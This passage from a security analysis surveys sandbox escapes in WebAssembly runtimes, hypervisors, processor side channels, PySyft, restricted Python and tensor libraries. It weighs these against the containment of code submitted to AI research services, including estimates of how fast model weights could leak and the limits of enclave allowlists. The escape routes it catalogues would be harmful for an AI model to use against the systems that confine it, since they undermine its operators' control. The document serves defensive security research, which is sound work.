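Wasmtime has a longer public record than most runtimes, partly because its developers publish so much. The available evidence suggests that other runtimes fail in similar places. GCVE's *Symlink bypasses filesystem sandbox* (2024) describes a flaw in Wasmer, another runtime, that let guests get around its file restrictions through a symbolic link. Wasmtime blocked the same attempt, according to the report. Two years later, an escape through links in Wasmtime also became public.

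WebAssembly Micro Runtime (WAMR) is a small runtime in C that can interpret guests without compiling them to machine code. In November 2026, stack.watch listed three boundary failures in it. A host function that reports events checked that the guest had supplied room for one event, but could then write several. The loader read a program twice, first to work out how much memory it needed and then to fill that memory. The two readings could differ, so the loader could write past the end of the memory before the guest had run any instructions. Finally, WAMR's validation accepted an invalid type in the starting value of a variable, which let the guest read up to 12 bytes of leftover host memory for each such variable.

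These flaws are probably more relevant to a tensor service than anything in Cranelift. An interpreter avoids errors in generated machine code, but it still has to read the program, allocate memory and write results of the right size. A tensor operation that calculates the shape of its output in one part of the code and writes the output in another could fail in the same way as the WAMR loader.

Academic studies of runtime bugs have larger samples, but most of the bugs are not security flaws. *eWAPA* (2024), a paper on runtime performance, summarizes two of them. Wang and colleagues analysed 867 bugs in four runtimes, and Romano and colleagues analysed 1,200 bugs in three compilers that produce WebAssembly. *Characterizing and Detecting WebAssembly Runtime Bugs* (2023) classified bug reports from Wasmer, Wasmtime and WAMR by cause and by type of fix. Each of these three runtimes had more than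 100,000 lines of code, even though WebAssembly has few instructions.

*Research on WebAssembly Runtimes* (2024), a survey of 98 papers, describes a tool that searched for known error patterns and found 60 new bugs. Developers had confirmed 13 and fixed 9 of them when the researchers reported their results. Only two of the 98 papers were about security issues in runtimes, so the academic literature cannot supply a failure rate.

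Several groups have tested runtimes by running the same program on two or more of them and comparing the results. Because WebAssembly has a formal specification, any disagreement means that at least one runtime is wrong. This method is good at finding incorrect arithmetic but less suited to finding failures of the sandbox boundary, since a runtime with a flawed sandbox may still return the right result for a program that never tries to escape.

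### Proving the compiler right

WebAssembly's precise definition also makes it a good subject for proofs. Researchers have tried three approaches, which differ in what they prove and in what the operator still has to trust.

| Approach | What it establishes | What the operator must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| vWasm | Every program the compiler produces stays inside its memory | Host functions, and the proof's assumptions about the processor |
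| VeriWasm | One particular compiled program stays inside its sandbox | The checker and the host functions |
| Verification of Cranelift's rules | Each replacement of an operation by machine instructions gives the same result | The rest of the compiler, the runtime and the host functions |

vWasm, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2022, is a compiler with a machine-checked proof of confinement. The proof does not establish that compiled programs give the right answers. That makes it easier to complete, and for a sandbox it is enough, because a guest that calculates the wrong number inside its own memory harms only itself.

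VeriWasm, from a team led by researchers at the University of California San Diego, examines the machine code a compiler has produced and rejects it unless it can show that the code stays within bounds. Errors in the compiler then don't endanger the host, as long as the checker is sound. A checker can also be much smaller than a compiler. VeriWasm was built for x86-64, so it would not have caught the April flaw on ARM64.

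The third approach concerns Cranelift, the compiler that Wasmtime's users actually run. Cranelift has a long list of rules for replacing patterns of operations with machine instructions. Researchers expressed the rules mathematically and used automated tools to check that the original and the replacement produce the same result for every possible input. They published the work at peer-reviewed conferences, and the Bytecode Alliance listed it among Wasmtime's security measures.

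The critical Cranelift flaw of April 2026 was in one of these rules. Developers had introduced the error in version 32.0.0, about a year earlier. Nobody had updated the mathematical model to include that version's changes, so the proof was correct only for older code. When the team updated the model, the verification tool found the same error that the language models had found. The Bytecode Alliance now plans to run the verification on every change to the rules, much as eBPF's developers use Agni.

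No proof appears to have covered any of the year's other boundary failures. The compiler flaws of October and December involved the numbering of values and the placing of jumps, which are separate from the replacement rules. A confinement proof like vWasm's or a checker like VeriWasm targets the consequences of such errors anywhere in the compiler, so either might have stopped them if someone had extended it to Cranelift's current output. Neither would have prevented the file escapes, because the compiled guest code behaved correctly in those cases.

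## Hypervisors: keeping virtual machines apart

A hypervisor gives untrusted code what looks like a whole computer, whereas WebAssembly gives it a small language. Each customer runs a complete operating system, called the guest, on a virtual machine. The guest may use almost every processor instruction, and the processor runs most of them directly. When the guest tries something that could affect the rest of the machine, the processor stops it and hands control to the hypervisor. Security therefore depends on the hypervisor code that a guest's actions can reach.

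Three hypervisors have long public records. Xen is an open-source project that dates from 2003. KVM is part of Linux and usually works with a separate program, QEMU, which imitates hardware devices. VMware's ESXi is a commercial product that many companies run in their own data centres.

### What a guest can reach

A guest can reach the hypervisor's code in four main ways. The hypervisor imitates some processor features, such as timers and rarer instructions. It controls which parts of physical memory each guest can use. It imitates devices such as disks and network cards, because guests can't all drive the same physical card. And it accepts direct requests from guests, called hypercalls, much as an operating system accepts requests from programs.

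In *Characterizing Hypervisor Vulnerabilities in Cloud Computing Servers* (2013), Perez-Botero, Szefer and Lee sorted every CVE they could find for Xen and KVM up to July 2012 by the function that failed. Chandramouli and colleagues at NIST did the same for CVEs from 2016 and 2017.

| Function | Xen, to July 2012 | KVM, to July 2012 | Xen, 2016–17 | KVM, 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 20 | 15 | 24 | 4 |
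| Memory management | 4 | 2 | 34 | 5 |
| Virtual processors | 6 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Handling of stopped instructions | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hypercalls | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Everything else | 23 | 7 | 15 | 4 |
| Total | 59 | 38 | 83 | 20 |

Emulated devices accounted for more than a third of the flaws in the earlier period. QEMU can imitate many kinds of device, and several models of each, so it contains a lot of code. The devices also accept long sequences of commands and data of varying length, which are easy to mishandle in C. Perez-Botero and colleagues recommended replacing the overlapping models with a small set of carefully written ones.

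The code that handles stopped instructions had a better record. Most of its flaws could only crash a machine, which Perez-Botero and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of its data. On Intel processors, for example, the fields that describe a virtual processor have fixed 32-bit codes, so a guest can't supply one that is too long. This supports a version of the simplicity claim based on the form of the input rather than the number of operations.

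Unused devices can be dangerous too. The Xen Project's list of advisories includes a 2015 flaw in QEMU's emulated floppy disk drive that let a guest gain control beyond its own virtual machine, though few cloud customers probably needed a floppy drive. A flaw in an emulated network card allowed another escape a month later.

By 2016–17, memory management had overtaken devices as a source of flaws in Xen. Chandramouli and colleagues searched for the words "Xen" and "KVM", so they would have missed QEMU flaws whose descriptions mentioned neither, which may explain part of the difference. But Xen's memory code did have real flaws, including one that had been there for years.

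### The Xen flaw that lasted up to seven years

An operating system keeps page tables, which translate the addresses programs use into locations in real memory. In Xen's older method, paravirtualization, the guest operating system is written to run on a virtual machine and changes its page tables through Xen. Xen checks each change, because a guest that could write to its page tables directly could give itself access to any memory on the computer. Xen is a verifier here, although it checks table entries instead of programs.

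In October 2015, the Xen Project's advisory *x86* (2015) disclosed that a guest could avoid one of these checks by using unusually large pages. The guest could then write to memory that Xen needed to keep read-only and take control of the whole system. The flaw affected every version from 3.4 onward, and turning off the option for large pages did not help.

Dark Reading's *Xen patches worst ever virtual machine escape vulnerability* reported that nobody had detected the flaw for seven years. Xen was open source and large cloud companies depended on it, so many capable people had a reason to look for flaws. An engineer at Alibaba found this one. According to SecurityWeek, the developers of Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system built on Xen, called it probably the worst Xen flaw they had seen.

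Only paravirtualized guests could exploit the flaw. Newer guests rely on a second set of page tables that the processor applies and the guest can't change, so Xen doesn't have to check the guest's own tables. This removes a class of mistakes, but Xen still has to manage the second set. Xen Project's *Use after free of paging structures in EPT* disclosed a flaw in that management in March 2026. To save time, Xen delayed clearing the processor's stored copies of old table entries, but it freed the memory that held the tables without waiting. For a short time a guest could use an outdated entry to reach memory that wasn't its own. The advisory offers no protection other than the patch.

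### Separating escapes from crashes

Many flaws in hypervisor records only crash or stall the host. These matter to a cloud company because every customer on that host loses service at once, but they aren't boundary failures.

In the NIST figures, 44 of the 83 Xen flaws from 2016–17 could only deny service, and the other 39 had some other effect. For KVM, 14 flaws could only deny service and 6 had some other effect. That gives at most about 20 possible boundary failures a year for Xen and 3 for KVM. These are upper limits because some of the flaws only gave a program more control inside its own guest. KVM's lower figure doesn't show that it was safer. Chandramouli and colleagues think Xen's larger number of users explains part of the gap, and the missing QEMU flaws would probably explain some more.

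Xen's annual total then fell from 33 advisories in 2022 to 23 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. In the first seven months of 2026 the project published 32. According to GCVE's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Xen*, advisory numbers had reached 520 by 13 October, which was 44 more than at the end of 2025.

At least eight of the 32 advisories from January to July describe possible boundary failures in Xen's own code.

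| Month | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| March | Old page-table entries remained in use after Xen had freed the tables |
| April | A guest could change how it shared memory while Xen was still setting up the sharing |
| June | Xen mishandled its list of the device ports a guest could use |
| June | After an error, Xen's record of the current page tables could be wrong |
| July | Xen could check permission for one page and then copy another |
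| July | Xen checked whether a feature was on without holding the right lock |
| July | Xen did not check that a caller had supplied enough buffers |
| July | A guest could ask Xen to reclaim memory that was not ordinary memory |

The first July flaw is the same kind of mistake as the critical Cranelift flaw, in which Wasmtime checked one address and used another. Two of the others came from earlier repairs. The April flaw, described in Xen Project's *grant table v2 race in status page mapping*, remained after two attempts in 2021 to fix related problems. The second June flaw, described in Xen Project's *x86*, affected any version with the fix for a 2023 flaw.

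Not all eight are equally certain. For the April flaw, the project wrote only that a guest gaining control "cannot be excluded". Other advisories are clearly outside the count. Xen Project's *domctl lock open to abuse*, for example, describes a way for one part of the system to delay another.

Eight in seven months is about 14 a year, and at that rate a year without a boundary failure would be very unlikely. The rate may not last, because 2026 was also when AI tools uncovered a backlog of old flaws in other projects.

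KVM's flaws are harder to count now that they appear among the thousands of Linux kernel CVEs. Alsawaf sorted the entries since July 2026 and found at least one serious flaw that a guest could reach. KVM therefore still has boundary failures, but the period is too short and the selection too strict to give a yearly rate.

### VMware, contests and rewards

VMware's source code is not public, which limits what can be learned from its vulnerability record. Perez-Botero and colleagues left it out of their study because its public CVEs came from outsiders and mostly concerned its web-based management tools. They found only three CVEs for Microsoft's Hyper-V, which is also closed-source, and did not treat the small number as evidence of security.

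Attackers have nevertheless found ways out of VMware's virtual machines. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, fixed three flaws reported by Microsoft and said it had seen signs that attackers had already used them. The most serious flaw was in a channel between virtual machines and the host. It let an attacker with administrator rights in a virtual machine run code on the host, in the process that manages that virtual machine. The second flaw let an attacker in that process write to the host's kernel. The third exposed the contents of memory through a file-sharing feature. The US government added all three to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

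Two months later, contestants broke ESXi for the first time at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for attacks on up-to-date products. STAR Labs, a security company in Singapore, won $150,000 for its attack. In July Broadcom fixed four flaws from the contest, in VMware's virtual network card, its virtual disk controller and two communication channels. The parts of a hypervisor that imitate or replace devices were therefore still a weak point more than a decade after the Princeton study.

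An unclaimed prize at a hacking contest is weak evidence that a hypervisor is secure. Nobody broke ESXi at Pwn2Own until May 2025, but attackers had been using flaws in it before Broadcom fixed them in March of that year.

Google runs a reward programme for KVM, called kvmCTF, modelled on its programmes for the Linux kernel and V8. It planned to pay $99,999 for a full escape from a virtual machine when it announced the programme in 2023, but raised this to $250,000 by the time the programme opened in 2024. It offers smaller amounts for reading or writing the host's memory. Only flaws in KVM itself qualify, so the results provide no evidence about QEMU's security. The reward for a full escape is about 25 times what v8CTF pays for an exploit of V8, which suggests that Google considers a KVM escape much harder to produce, but doesn't show how many such flaws remain.

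### How much a narrower configuration helps

Qubes OS provides a direct measure of how much security an operator gains by turning features off. It runs each group of a user's programs in a separate Xen virtual machine, so that a malicious email attachment, for instance, can't reach the user's bank details. Its developers disable many Xen features and publish a tally of which Xen security advisories affect Qubes.

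De Gregorio (2026) reports in *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* that 113 of the 464 Xen advisories up to 27 January 2026, or 24%, affected Qubes. Its narrower configuration does not account for all of the other 351, because the tally also counts an advisory as not affecting Qubes if the flaw can only crash the host. If the NIST proportions for 2016–17 hold for the whole period, only about 218 of the 464 advisories involved anything worse than a host crash, and Qubes was exposed to about half of those.

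Two batches of Xen Security Advisories (XSAs) from 2026 allow a more direct comparison because the developers published their reasons (Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-07-28* (2026) and *XSAs released on 2026-09-08* (2026)).

| Effect on Qubes | Advisories in the two batches |
|---|---|
| Affected Qubes | 4 |
| Did not: could only deny service | 5 |
| Did not: leaked a virtual machine's information only to itself | 1 |
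| Did not: Qubes doesn't use the feature | 8 |

Excluding the six that were not boundary failures for anyone, Qubes was exposed to 4 of 12. The other eight were in features it doesn't use, but a few of them may also have been only crashes, so the configuration removed at most two-thirds of the boundary failures. A reduction of between a half and two-thirds is a good result for turning off features nobody needs, and is close to the estimated benefit of turning off the JIT in V8.

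The benefit seems to have shrunk. According to Qubes OS's *Xen Security Advisory (XSA) Tracker* (2017), only 17 of 203 advisories (8%) had affected Qubes by March 2017. Of the 261 since then, 96 (37%) did. One likely reason is the wave of processor flaws that began in 2018, which an operator can't avoid by switching off a few features of Xen. De Gregorio also points out that the developers may have changed how they apply their rules.

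The Qubes OS index lists three security bulletins for 2025, all about processors. The bulletins for January to July 2026 cover six flaws in Xen's own code. Xen, like Wasmtime, had a bad year just after a year with no boundary failures in its software.

Counting all six flaws overstates the danger to a standard Qubes computer. Qubes OS's *QSB-116* (2026) explains that one did not affect the default configuration. Two others mattered in that configuration only to an attacker who had already taken over QEMU, because Qubes runs QEMU in its own small virtual machine. That leaves at most three flaws in 19 months, or 1.9 a year, which implies an 85% chance of at least one in a given year. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that chance runs from about 32% to nearly 100%.

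Qubes's own code has also failed. De Gregorio traces 87 of the 109 bulletins from 2011 to August 2025 to Xen, processors and other outside components, and the other 22 to the code the Qubes developers wrote to connect and control the virtual machines. The developers have kept this code small. For example, the part that displays windows from different virtual machines adds only about 2,500 lines to the most privileged virtual machine. Flaws in the Qubes code have still led to about one and a half bulletins a year.

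### Firecracker and gVisor

Qubes turns off features of a large hypervisor. Amazon and Google have instead written smaller replacements for the parts that untrusted code can reach.

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs, and released it as open source in 2018. Firecracker replaces QEMU but still uses KVM. At its release it offered a guest little more than a network card, a disk, a text console and a partial keyboard controller used only to shut the machine down. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust, compared with more than 1.4 million lines of code in QEMU. Each Firecracker process also runs inside another sandbox, so an attacker who takes it over gains little.

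The reduction is smaller if one also counts KVM, which the guest depends on in both cases. The same engineers put KVM at about 120,000 lines, so QEMU and KVM together are about nine times the size of Firecracker and KVM, compared with 28 times for QEMU and Firecracker alone. A boundary failure in KVM could affect either combination.

Firecracker's early record is short but includes a boundary failure. In 2019 Amazon fixed a flaw in the communication channel between guest and host, which it had added only a few months before. The flaw let a guest make Firecracker read or write past the end of a buffer. This was possible even in Rust because code that handles a guest's memory has to bypass some of the language's checks. Other early flaws could only exhaust memory or stop network traffic. Amazon has a strong reason to look for flaws, and more reason than outside researchers, because it relies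 on Firecracker for both Lambda and Fargate, which runs customers' containers (packaged programs with the files they need).

Google's gVisor isolates a program by imitating the operating system's kernel rather than a whole computer. A program normally makes system calls to have the kernel open files or send data. gVisor intercepts these calls and answers them from a second kernel, so the untrusted program never calls the real kernel directly. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and is written in Go, a memory-safe language. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin found that gVisor supported 211 types of system call in 2019 and needed only 55 types of call to the real kernel to carry them out.

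gVisor puts a rich language on top of a restricted interface. An attacker has to get through about 200,000 lines of Go, then find a flaw that the 55 calls can reach. Google uses gVisor for services that run customers' code, including App Engine and Cloud Run, and offers it to customers of its container service.

An early gVisor flaw shows how a whitelist can fail. In 2018, the filter that limited gVisor's calls to the real kernel still allowed one that renames files, so an attacker could rename files on the host. The call worked as designed, but it should not have been on the list. Another flaw from that year let an attacker overwrite the memory of other programs in the same sandbox. It would have broken the separation between customers only if an operator had put several of them in one sandbox.

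A few flaws in the early years of two systems aren't enough to establish a failure rate. The designs do limit what one failure exposes, as Chrome's separate processes do. seL4 is an extreme example of this approach, a very small kernel whose developers have proved that its code matches its specification.

### Leaks through the processor

Even a hypervisor with no errors can leak information, because its guests share a processor. A processor saves time by predicting what a program will do next and starting that work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work has already changed the contents of the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A program can detect some of these changes by timing its own reads, and can use the timings to work out data it isn't allowed to read.

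Researchers disclosed the first attacks of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018. By late February the Xen Project had reached version 12 of its advisory on them. L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) followed later that year and affected many Intel processors. It let a guest read any data in the fastest cache of the processor core it was using, including data from the hypervisor or another guest. Hypervisors now clear that cache before returning to a guest. Where two guests could use the same core at once, operators also had to keep them on separate cores or turn off the feature that lets two programs share a core.

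Processor flaws have continued to appear at a steady rate. De Gregorio counts 23 among the 73 Qubes bulletins from 2018 to August 2025, or about three a year, and none before 2018. Two more Qubes bulletins in the spring of 2026 concerned AMD processors. One, which Linux Compatible's *QSB-112* (2026) reprints, covered a leak of data left behind in the circuit that divides numbers. The other covered a more serious flaw that could corrupt the processor's store of decoded instructions. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper privilege management in Xen* (2026) notes that this flaw could let a guest gain control of the host on chips with AMD's Zen 2 design.

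In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published an attack called VMScape. Processors already had defences meant to stop a guest from influencing the predictions they make for the host. The researchers found that these defences protected the host's kernel but not QEMU, which runs as an ordinary program, so a guest could make the processor leak QEMU's memory. The problem affected all generations of AMD's Zen processors up to Zen 5, and some older Intel ones. Linux now clears the processor's stored predictions when it switches from a guest to QEMU, which slows most work by about 1%.

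On a Zen 4 processor, VMScape leaked about 32 bytes a second. At that speed, copying the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take roughly 800 years, but copying a 32-byte encryption key would take only a second. Some other processor leaks are much faster, so defenders can't assume that every leak will be this slow. Even so, leaks like these are probably a greater danger to keys, passwords and other researchers' prompts than to a large model's weights.

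A restricted language makes these attacks harder. A program with no clock can't easily time its own reads, which is why browser makers made JavaScript's clocks less precise in 2018. A program that can only request large tensor operations has little control over what is in the cache. But the person who submits a computation can still time the reply from outside. In 2018, researchers at Graz University of Technology used an attack called NetSpectre to leak data from a computer over a network, at only about 15 bits an hour, without running any of their own code on it. Since the attack works without submitted code, no limit on the language is certain to stop such leaks.

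The surest remedy is to give users who don't trust each other separate processors. This closes these channels, at least for leaks inside the processor, but gives up the savings that made sharing attractive to NNsight's designers. Confidential computing, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory, does not close the channels by itself.

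## Services that run submitted Python and tensor operations

Several newer systems resemble a lab's research service more closely than eBPF, browsers, WebAssembly and hypervisors do. PySyft runs researchers' Python next to private data, other products run Python with the dangerous parts removed, and libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch carry out the tensor operations. Their records are shorter, but they better indicate where such a service is likely to fail.

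### PySyft's human reviewer

OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft so that researchers can analyse data and models they aren't allowed to hold. The owner loads the private material onto a server, along with a fake version that has the same structure. A researcher writes a Python function that works on the fake version and submits it. In the example in OpenMined's *Part 4*, the owner of some breast cancer data reads the submitted code, tries it on the fake data, runs it on the real data and then approves the request. The owner can also attach rules about a function's inputs and outputs, such as a limit of one dataset and one run. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* presents these rules as a complement to manual code review, and the tutorial advises owners to watch for malicious requests.

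In PySyft versions up to 0.9.5, the owner's review was the only real barrier. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31220 Detail* (2026), published in May, PySyft did not check submitted code for dangerous operations such as opening files or running commands. After the owner approved a function, the server ran it inside its own process, without isolation. A malicious function that got past the owner could take over the whole server.

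The flaw's severity score of 9.8 is probably too high. The score in OSV's *GHSA-cfpg-c974-jfhq* (2026) is based on an attacker who needs no privileges and no help from anyone. But in the same record's description, the attacker submits code as a low-privileged user and an owner approves it. Changing those two inputs lowers the CVSS score to 8.0, which is still high. It is also debatable whether this was a boundary failure, since PySyft had no sandbox for the code to escape from.

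Like the eBPF verifier, PySyft's human reviewer was the last check before a program ran. Unlike the verifier, a person can judge whether a request fits its stated purpose, but people are slow and can miss malicious code that looks ordinary. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a timed 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used public stand-ins for their secrets: GPT-2 (a small, older model) and five rows of a biology dataset. Assembling, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes, including only about one minute of computing time. At 27 minutes per request, a reviewer could handle about 17 in an eight-hour day. Routine requests would probably go faster, but NDIF's users may send tasks that run in a fraction of a second.

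A month after the disclosure, GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) still listed no fix. Arawa's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) records no known attacks and no workaround from OpenMined. One could argue that the server was working as intended, because approved code is trusted code. OpenMined's later announcement, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, does not mention the flaw.

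### An allowlist for a commercial model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in March 2026 to work with OpenMined on confidential AI evaluations (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), published that August, describes the most ambitious use of PySyft so far. It reports that outside evaluators tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, and without Google seeing their test questions. Both sides sent their secrets to an enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even the cloud company running it can't read the contents.

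An enclave does not protect the two sides from each other's code. If the code could send data out, Google's could leak the questions and the evaluator's could leak the weights. Each side could read the other's code first, but that code may itself be secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes an allowlist. Any secret program consists of smaller functions, and ultimately of basic steps such as adding two tensors, which contain no secrets. The owner can hide parts of the code as long as a tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on the allowlist, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

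This is again the simplicity claim, which the trial could not fully test. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite relied on Google's own versions of some functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, according to the report, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI, one of the evaluators, knew this and accepted the arrangement. A researcher's experiment is usually far simpler than the code that runs a commercial model, so a lab might find it easier to keep researchers to an allowlist. But the trial suggests that people will make exceptions when an allowlist gets in the way of work they want done.

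The trial used PySyft 0.10, which is newer than the versions in the May advisory. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a vulnerability in any layer of the enclave's software could undo its guarantees. An enclave would hide the weights from the cloud company, but a flawed interpreter inside it could still expose them.

### Python with the dangerous parts removed

Other services let people run Python but block the parts that can reach files, other programs or the network. Many products do this with Pyodide, a version of the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. It runs inside a JavaScript program, so a product can offer Python without a separate server. The product's developers then ban the Python modules they consider dangerous.

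In August 2026 the security company Cyera reported that banning modules had failed to confine programs in all seven products its researchers tested. *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026) found that every product still allowed a standard module for calling C functions, which the developers had not recognized as a way out. Through that module, a program could reach functions that connect Pyodide to the surrounding JavaScript program, and then use whatever the JavaScript program could use.

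| Product | What it is for | Severity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Automating office tasks | 9.9 | Moved Python to a separate runner |
| Terrarium (Cohere) | Running code written by AI | 9.3 | No fix; Cohere closed the project |
| Grist | Spreadsheets | 9.1 | Moved Python to a host program with limited permissions |
| smolagents (Hugging Face) | Building AI agents | 8.3 | Removed the feature |
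| langchain-sandbox | Running code for AI agents | No CVE | Developers closed the project |
| stlite | Data apps | No CVE | Left isolation to whoever deploys it |
| cibuildwheel | Building and testing Python packages | No CVE | Left isolation to whoever deploys it |

WebAssembly's memory limits held in every case, but they don't restrict functions that the host makes available, and the developers had in effect supplied some they didn't know about. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68668* reports that n8n fixed its flaw in version 2.0.0 and lists no known attacks in an assessment from December 2025.

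All seven products failed, but this doesn't imply a failure rate near 100%, because the researchers did not choose the products at random. After finding the first two flaws, they looked for other products with the same weakness. One mistaken assumption accounts for all seven failures, so they are closer to one event than to seven when estimating how often new kinds of flaw appear.

The damage depended on the surrounding program. Grist's developers moved Python into Deno, a JavaScript system that requires explicit permission to open files, use the network or start other programs. smolagents already used Deno, but its default settings allowed starting other programs, so an escape was still serious. Terrarium's developers had fixed a different escape in its final release, but that fix did not stop this one.

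### Why bans on names keep failing

Long before Pyodide, Python included a "restricted execution" mode that was supposed to confine untrusted code. Python's developers disabled it in version 2.3 because of "known and not readily fixable security holes", according to Python's *Restricted Execution*.

Victor Stinner, a Python developer, made another attempt to sandbox Python in 2010 with pysandbox. Someone found the first way to escape it three months after its release, and others followed. In 2013, contestants in a security contest found two more in less than a day. One let a program read files through Python's error messages, which quote the line where an error occurred. Someone listing dangerous functions to block would probably not think to include error messages.

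Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, concluded after three years that "putting a sandbox in CPython is the wrong design" (CPython is the standard Python interpreter). Python lets programs examine their own internals in many ways, so blocking one route leaves others open. The sandbox also depended on the whole interpreter, including more than 126,000 lines of C. Each fix removed features from honest users, who by the end couldn't even delete an entry from a dictionary, a basic Python data structure. Stinner recommended running the entire Python process inside an external sandbox.

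RestrictedPython, a tool that permits only a subset of the language, has lasted longer. Its *Changes* lists four CVEs from 2023 to 2025 and a fifth flaw, from 2024, that had no CVE but might have allowed an escape. According to Ubuntu's *USN-7355-1*, two of the four CVEs could let an attacker run arbitrary code and the other two could leak information.

RestrictedPython had five boundary failures from 2021 to 2025, or one a year, which implies a 63% chance of at least one in a given year (95% interval 28% to 90%). This rate is lower than Wasmtime's 2.2 a year over the same period, but RestrictedPython probably gets much less attention from people looking for flaws. Its developers state in the documentation that it "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment".

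The most recent of the five came from a feature that Python 3.11 added for handling several errors at once. RestrictedPython permitted it from November 2022 until January 2025, when the developers removed it because it might allow an escape. They noted that their users probably didn't need it. The developers check each new version of Python for security problems, but they missed this one for more than two years. A lab that accepts ordinary Python would have to make the same checks for every release.

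### Loading a model without running its code

Loading a model file can run a program. Many model files use Python's pickle format, which contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call almost any function. Newer models may also come with Python code for parts that the standard libraries don't include. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with such code on five model-sharing sites.

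PyTorch addressed the pickle problem with a "weights-only" mode, which accepts instructions for building tensors and a few other simple objects and rejects the rest. This mode is a restricted interpreter for a very small language, and PyTorch's developers recommended it for files from unknown sources. In April 2025 they disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw with a severity of 9.3 that let a malicious file run arbitrary code even in weights-only mode, because the restriction did not cover an old file format. PyTorch 2.6, released in January, had already fixed the flaw by refusing that format in weights-only mode.

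vLLM, a popular program for running language models, had a similar flaw later that year. It has a setting that controls whether it may run Python code from a model's repository. Corgea's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config* describes a part of vLLM, for one family of models, that downloaded and ran such code even when the user had explicitly forbidden it. The advisory calls the flaw critical because it broke a documented safety boundary. The developers fixed it in version 0.11.1.

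The rule was simple in both programs, and nothing suggests it was the wrong one. The developers did not apply it on every path through the software, so code ran without going through the restriction. A research service could face the same problem if it let researchers upload small trained components, such as classifiers for activations, instead of only short lists of operations.

### Inside a tensor operation

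NNsight's original whitelist relied on the permitted operations being safe. The best evidence on whether such operations are safe comes from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, because for several years its developers published an advisory for nearly every flaw in an individual operation. They published a little over 30 of these advisories in 2020, about 200 in 2021, at least 150 in 2022 and about 20 in 2023.

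Most of these flaws could probably only crash the program, but some let operations read or write memory they shouldn't have. In 2020, an operation that splits text into short sequences failed to check one of its inputs and could return other contents of the program's memory. In 2021, an operation that multiplies matrices made up mostly of zeros had a flaw in how it handled empty matrices. It should have produced an empty result and written nothing, but it could try to write to the result anyway. Another advisory that year covered several operations that did not check the shapes of their inputs. TensorFlow's developers had found that problem while trying to make calculations on graphics processors repeatable.

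A simplified example shows how an operation with a one-line definition can go wrong. Suppose an operation produces a table with r rows and c columns, so it has to reserve room for r × c entries and then fill them, and the program stores that count in 8 bits, so numbers wrap around after 255.

| Step | Calculation | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct size of a 16 × 17 table | 16 × 17 | 272 |
| Room the program reserves | 272 − 256 | 16 |
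| Entries the program writes | One for each row and column | 272 |

The last 256 entries are written to memory that belongs to something else. Real programs use much larger numbers, but tensors can also be very large, and TensorFlow's advisories include many errors of this general kind. The operation is mathematically correct, and a reviewer who checked only whether "make a table" was a dangerous request would approve it.

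Each operation also has several implementations, for different processors and number formats, and a flaw may be in only one of them. Researchers at Brown University and elsewhere built IvySyn, a fuzzer that tests this low-level code directly. It helped the developers of TensorFlow and PyTorch find and fix 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities and led to 39 CVEs.

As with the Linux kernel, changes in the yearly count probably reflected how many people were looking and what the team chose to publish more than changes in the code. PyTorch has far fewer CVEs for individual operations, but IvySyn found flaws in both libraries, so PyTorch's short list is not strong evidence that its operations are safer. Many of TensorFlow's flaws were in specialised operations that a careful whitelist would leave out. Ordinary addition and multiplication get far more use, so a short list of common operations should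 be safer than TensorFlow as a whole.

TensorFlow's developers treat models as programs and warn in their security policy that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. They therefore do not consider an operation vulnerable merely because it writes a file, but would consider a matrix multiplication vulnerable if it let someone run arbitrary code. They accept that permitting only a few safe operations is possible in theory, but still recommend a sandbox. PyTorch's developers also treat models as programs and recommend running untrusted ones in an isolated environment.

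Ray is a system that spreads Python computations over many machines. Ray's *Security* says that Ray runs whatever code it receives, even an attack, and doesn't try to isolate jobs from one another. It advises developers who need isolation to use separate clusters of machines. The developers of TensorFlow, PyTorch and Ray all place the security boundary outside their own software, so a lab that used a whitelist of tensor operations as its only barrier would go against their advice.

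### Companies that host other people's models

Hosting companies already put an outer boundary around customers' models, usually by running them in containers, which share the machine's kernel. In 2024 the security company Wiz reported crossing the boundary between customers at three AI services.

On Hugging Face, Wiz's researchers uploaded a model in pickle format that ran their code when the service loaded it. They then used weaknesses in the company's cloud setup to gain access that could have exposed other customers' private models. On Replicate, which lets customers upload a whole container, they reached a queue that handled many customers' requests, and could have read or changed other people's prompts and results. On SAP AI Core, they started with an ordinary training job and reached other customers' files and cloud passwords.

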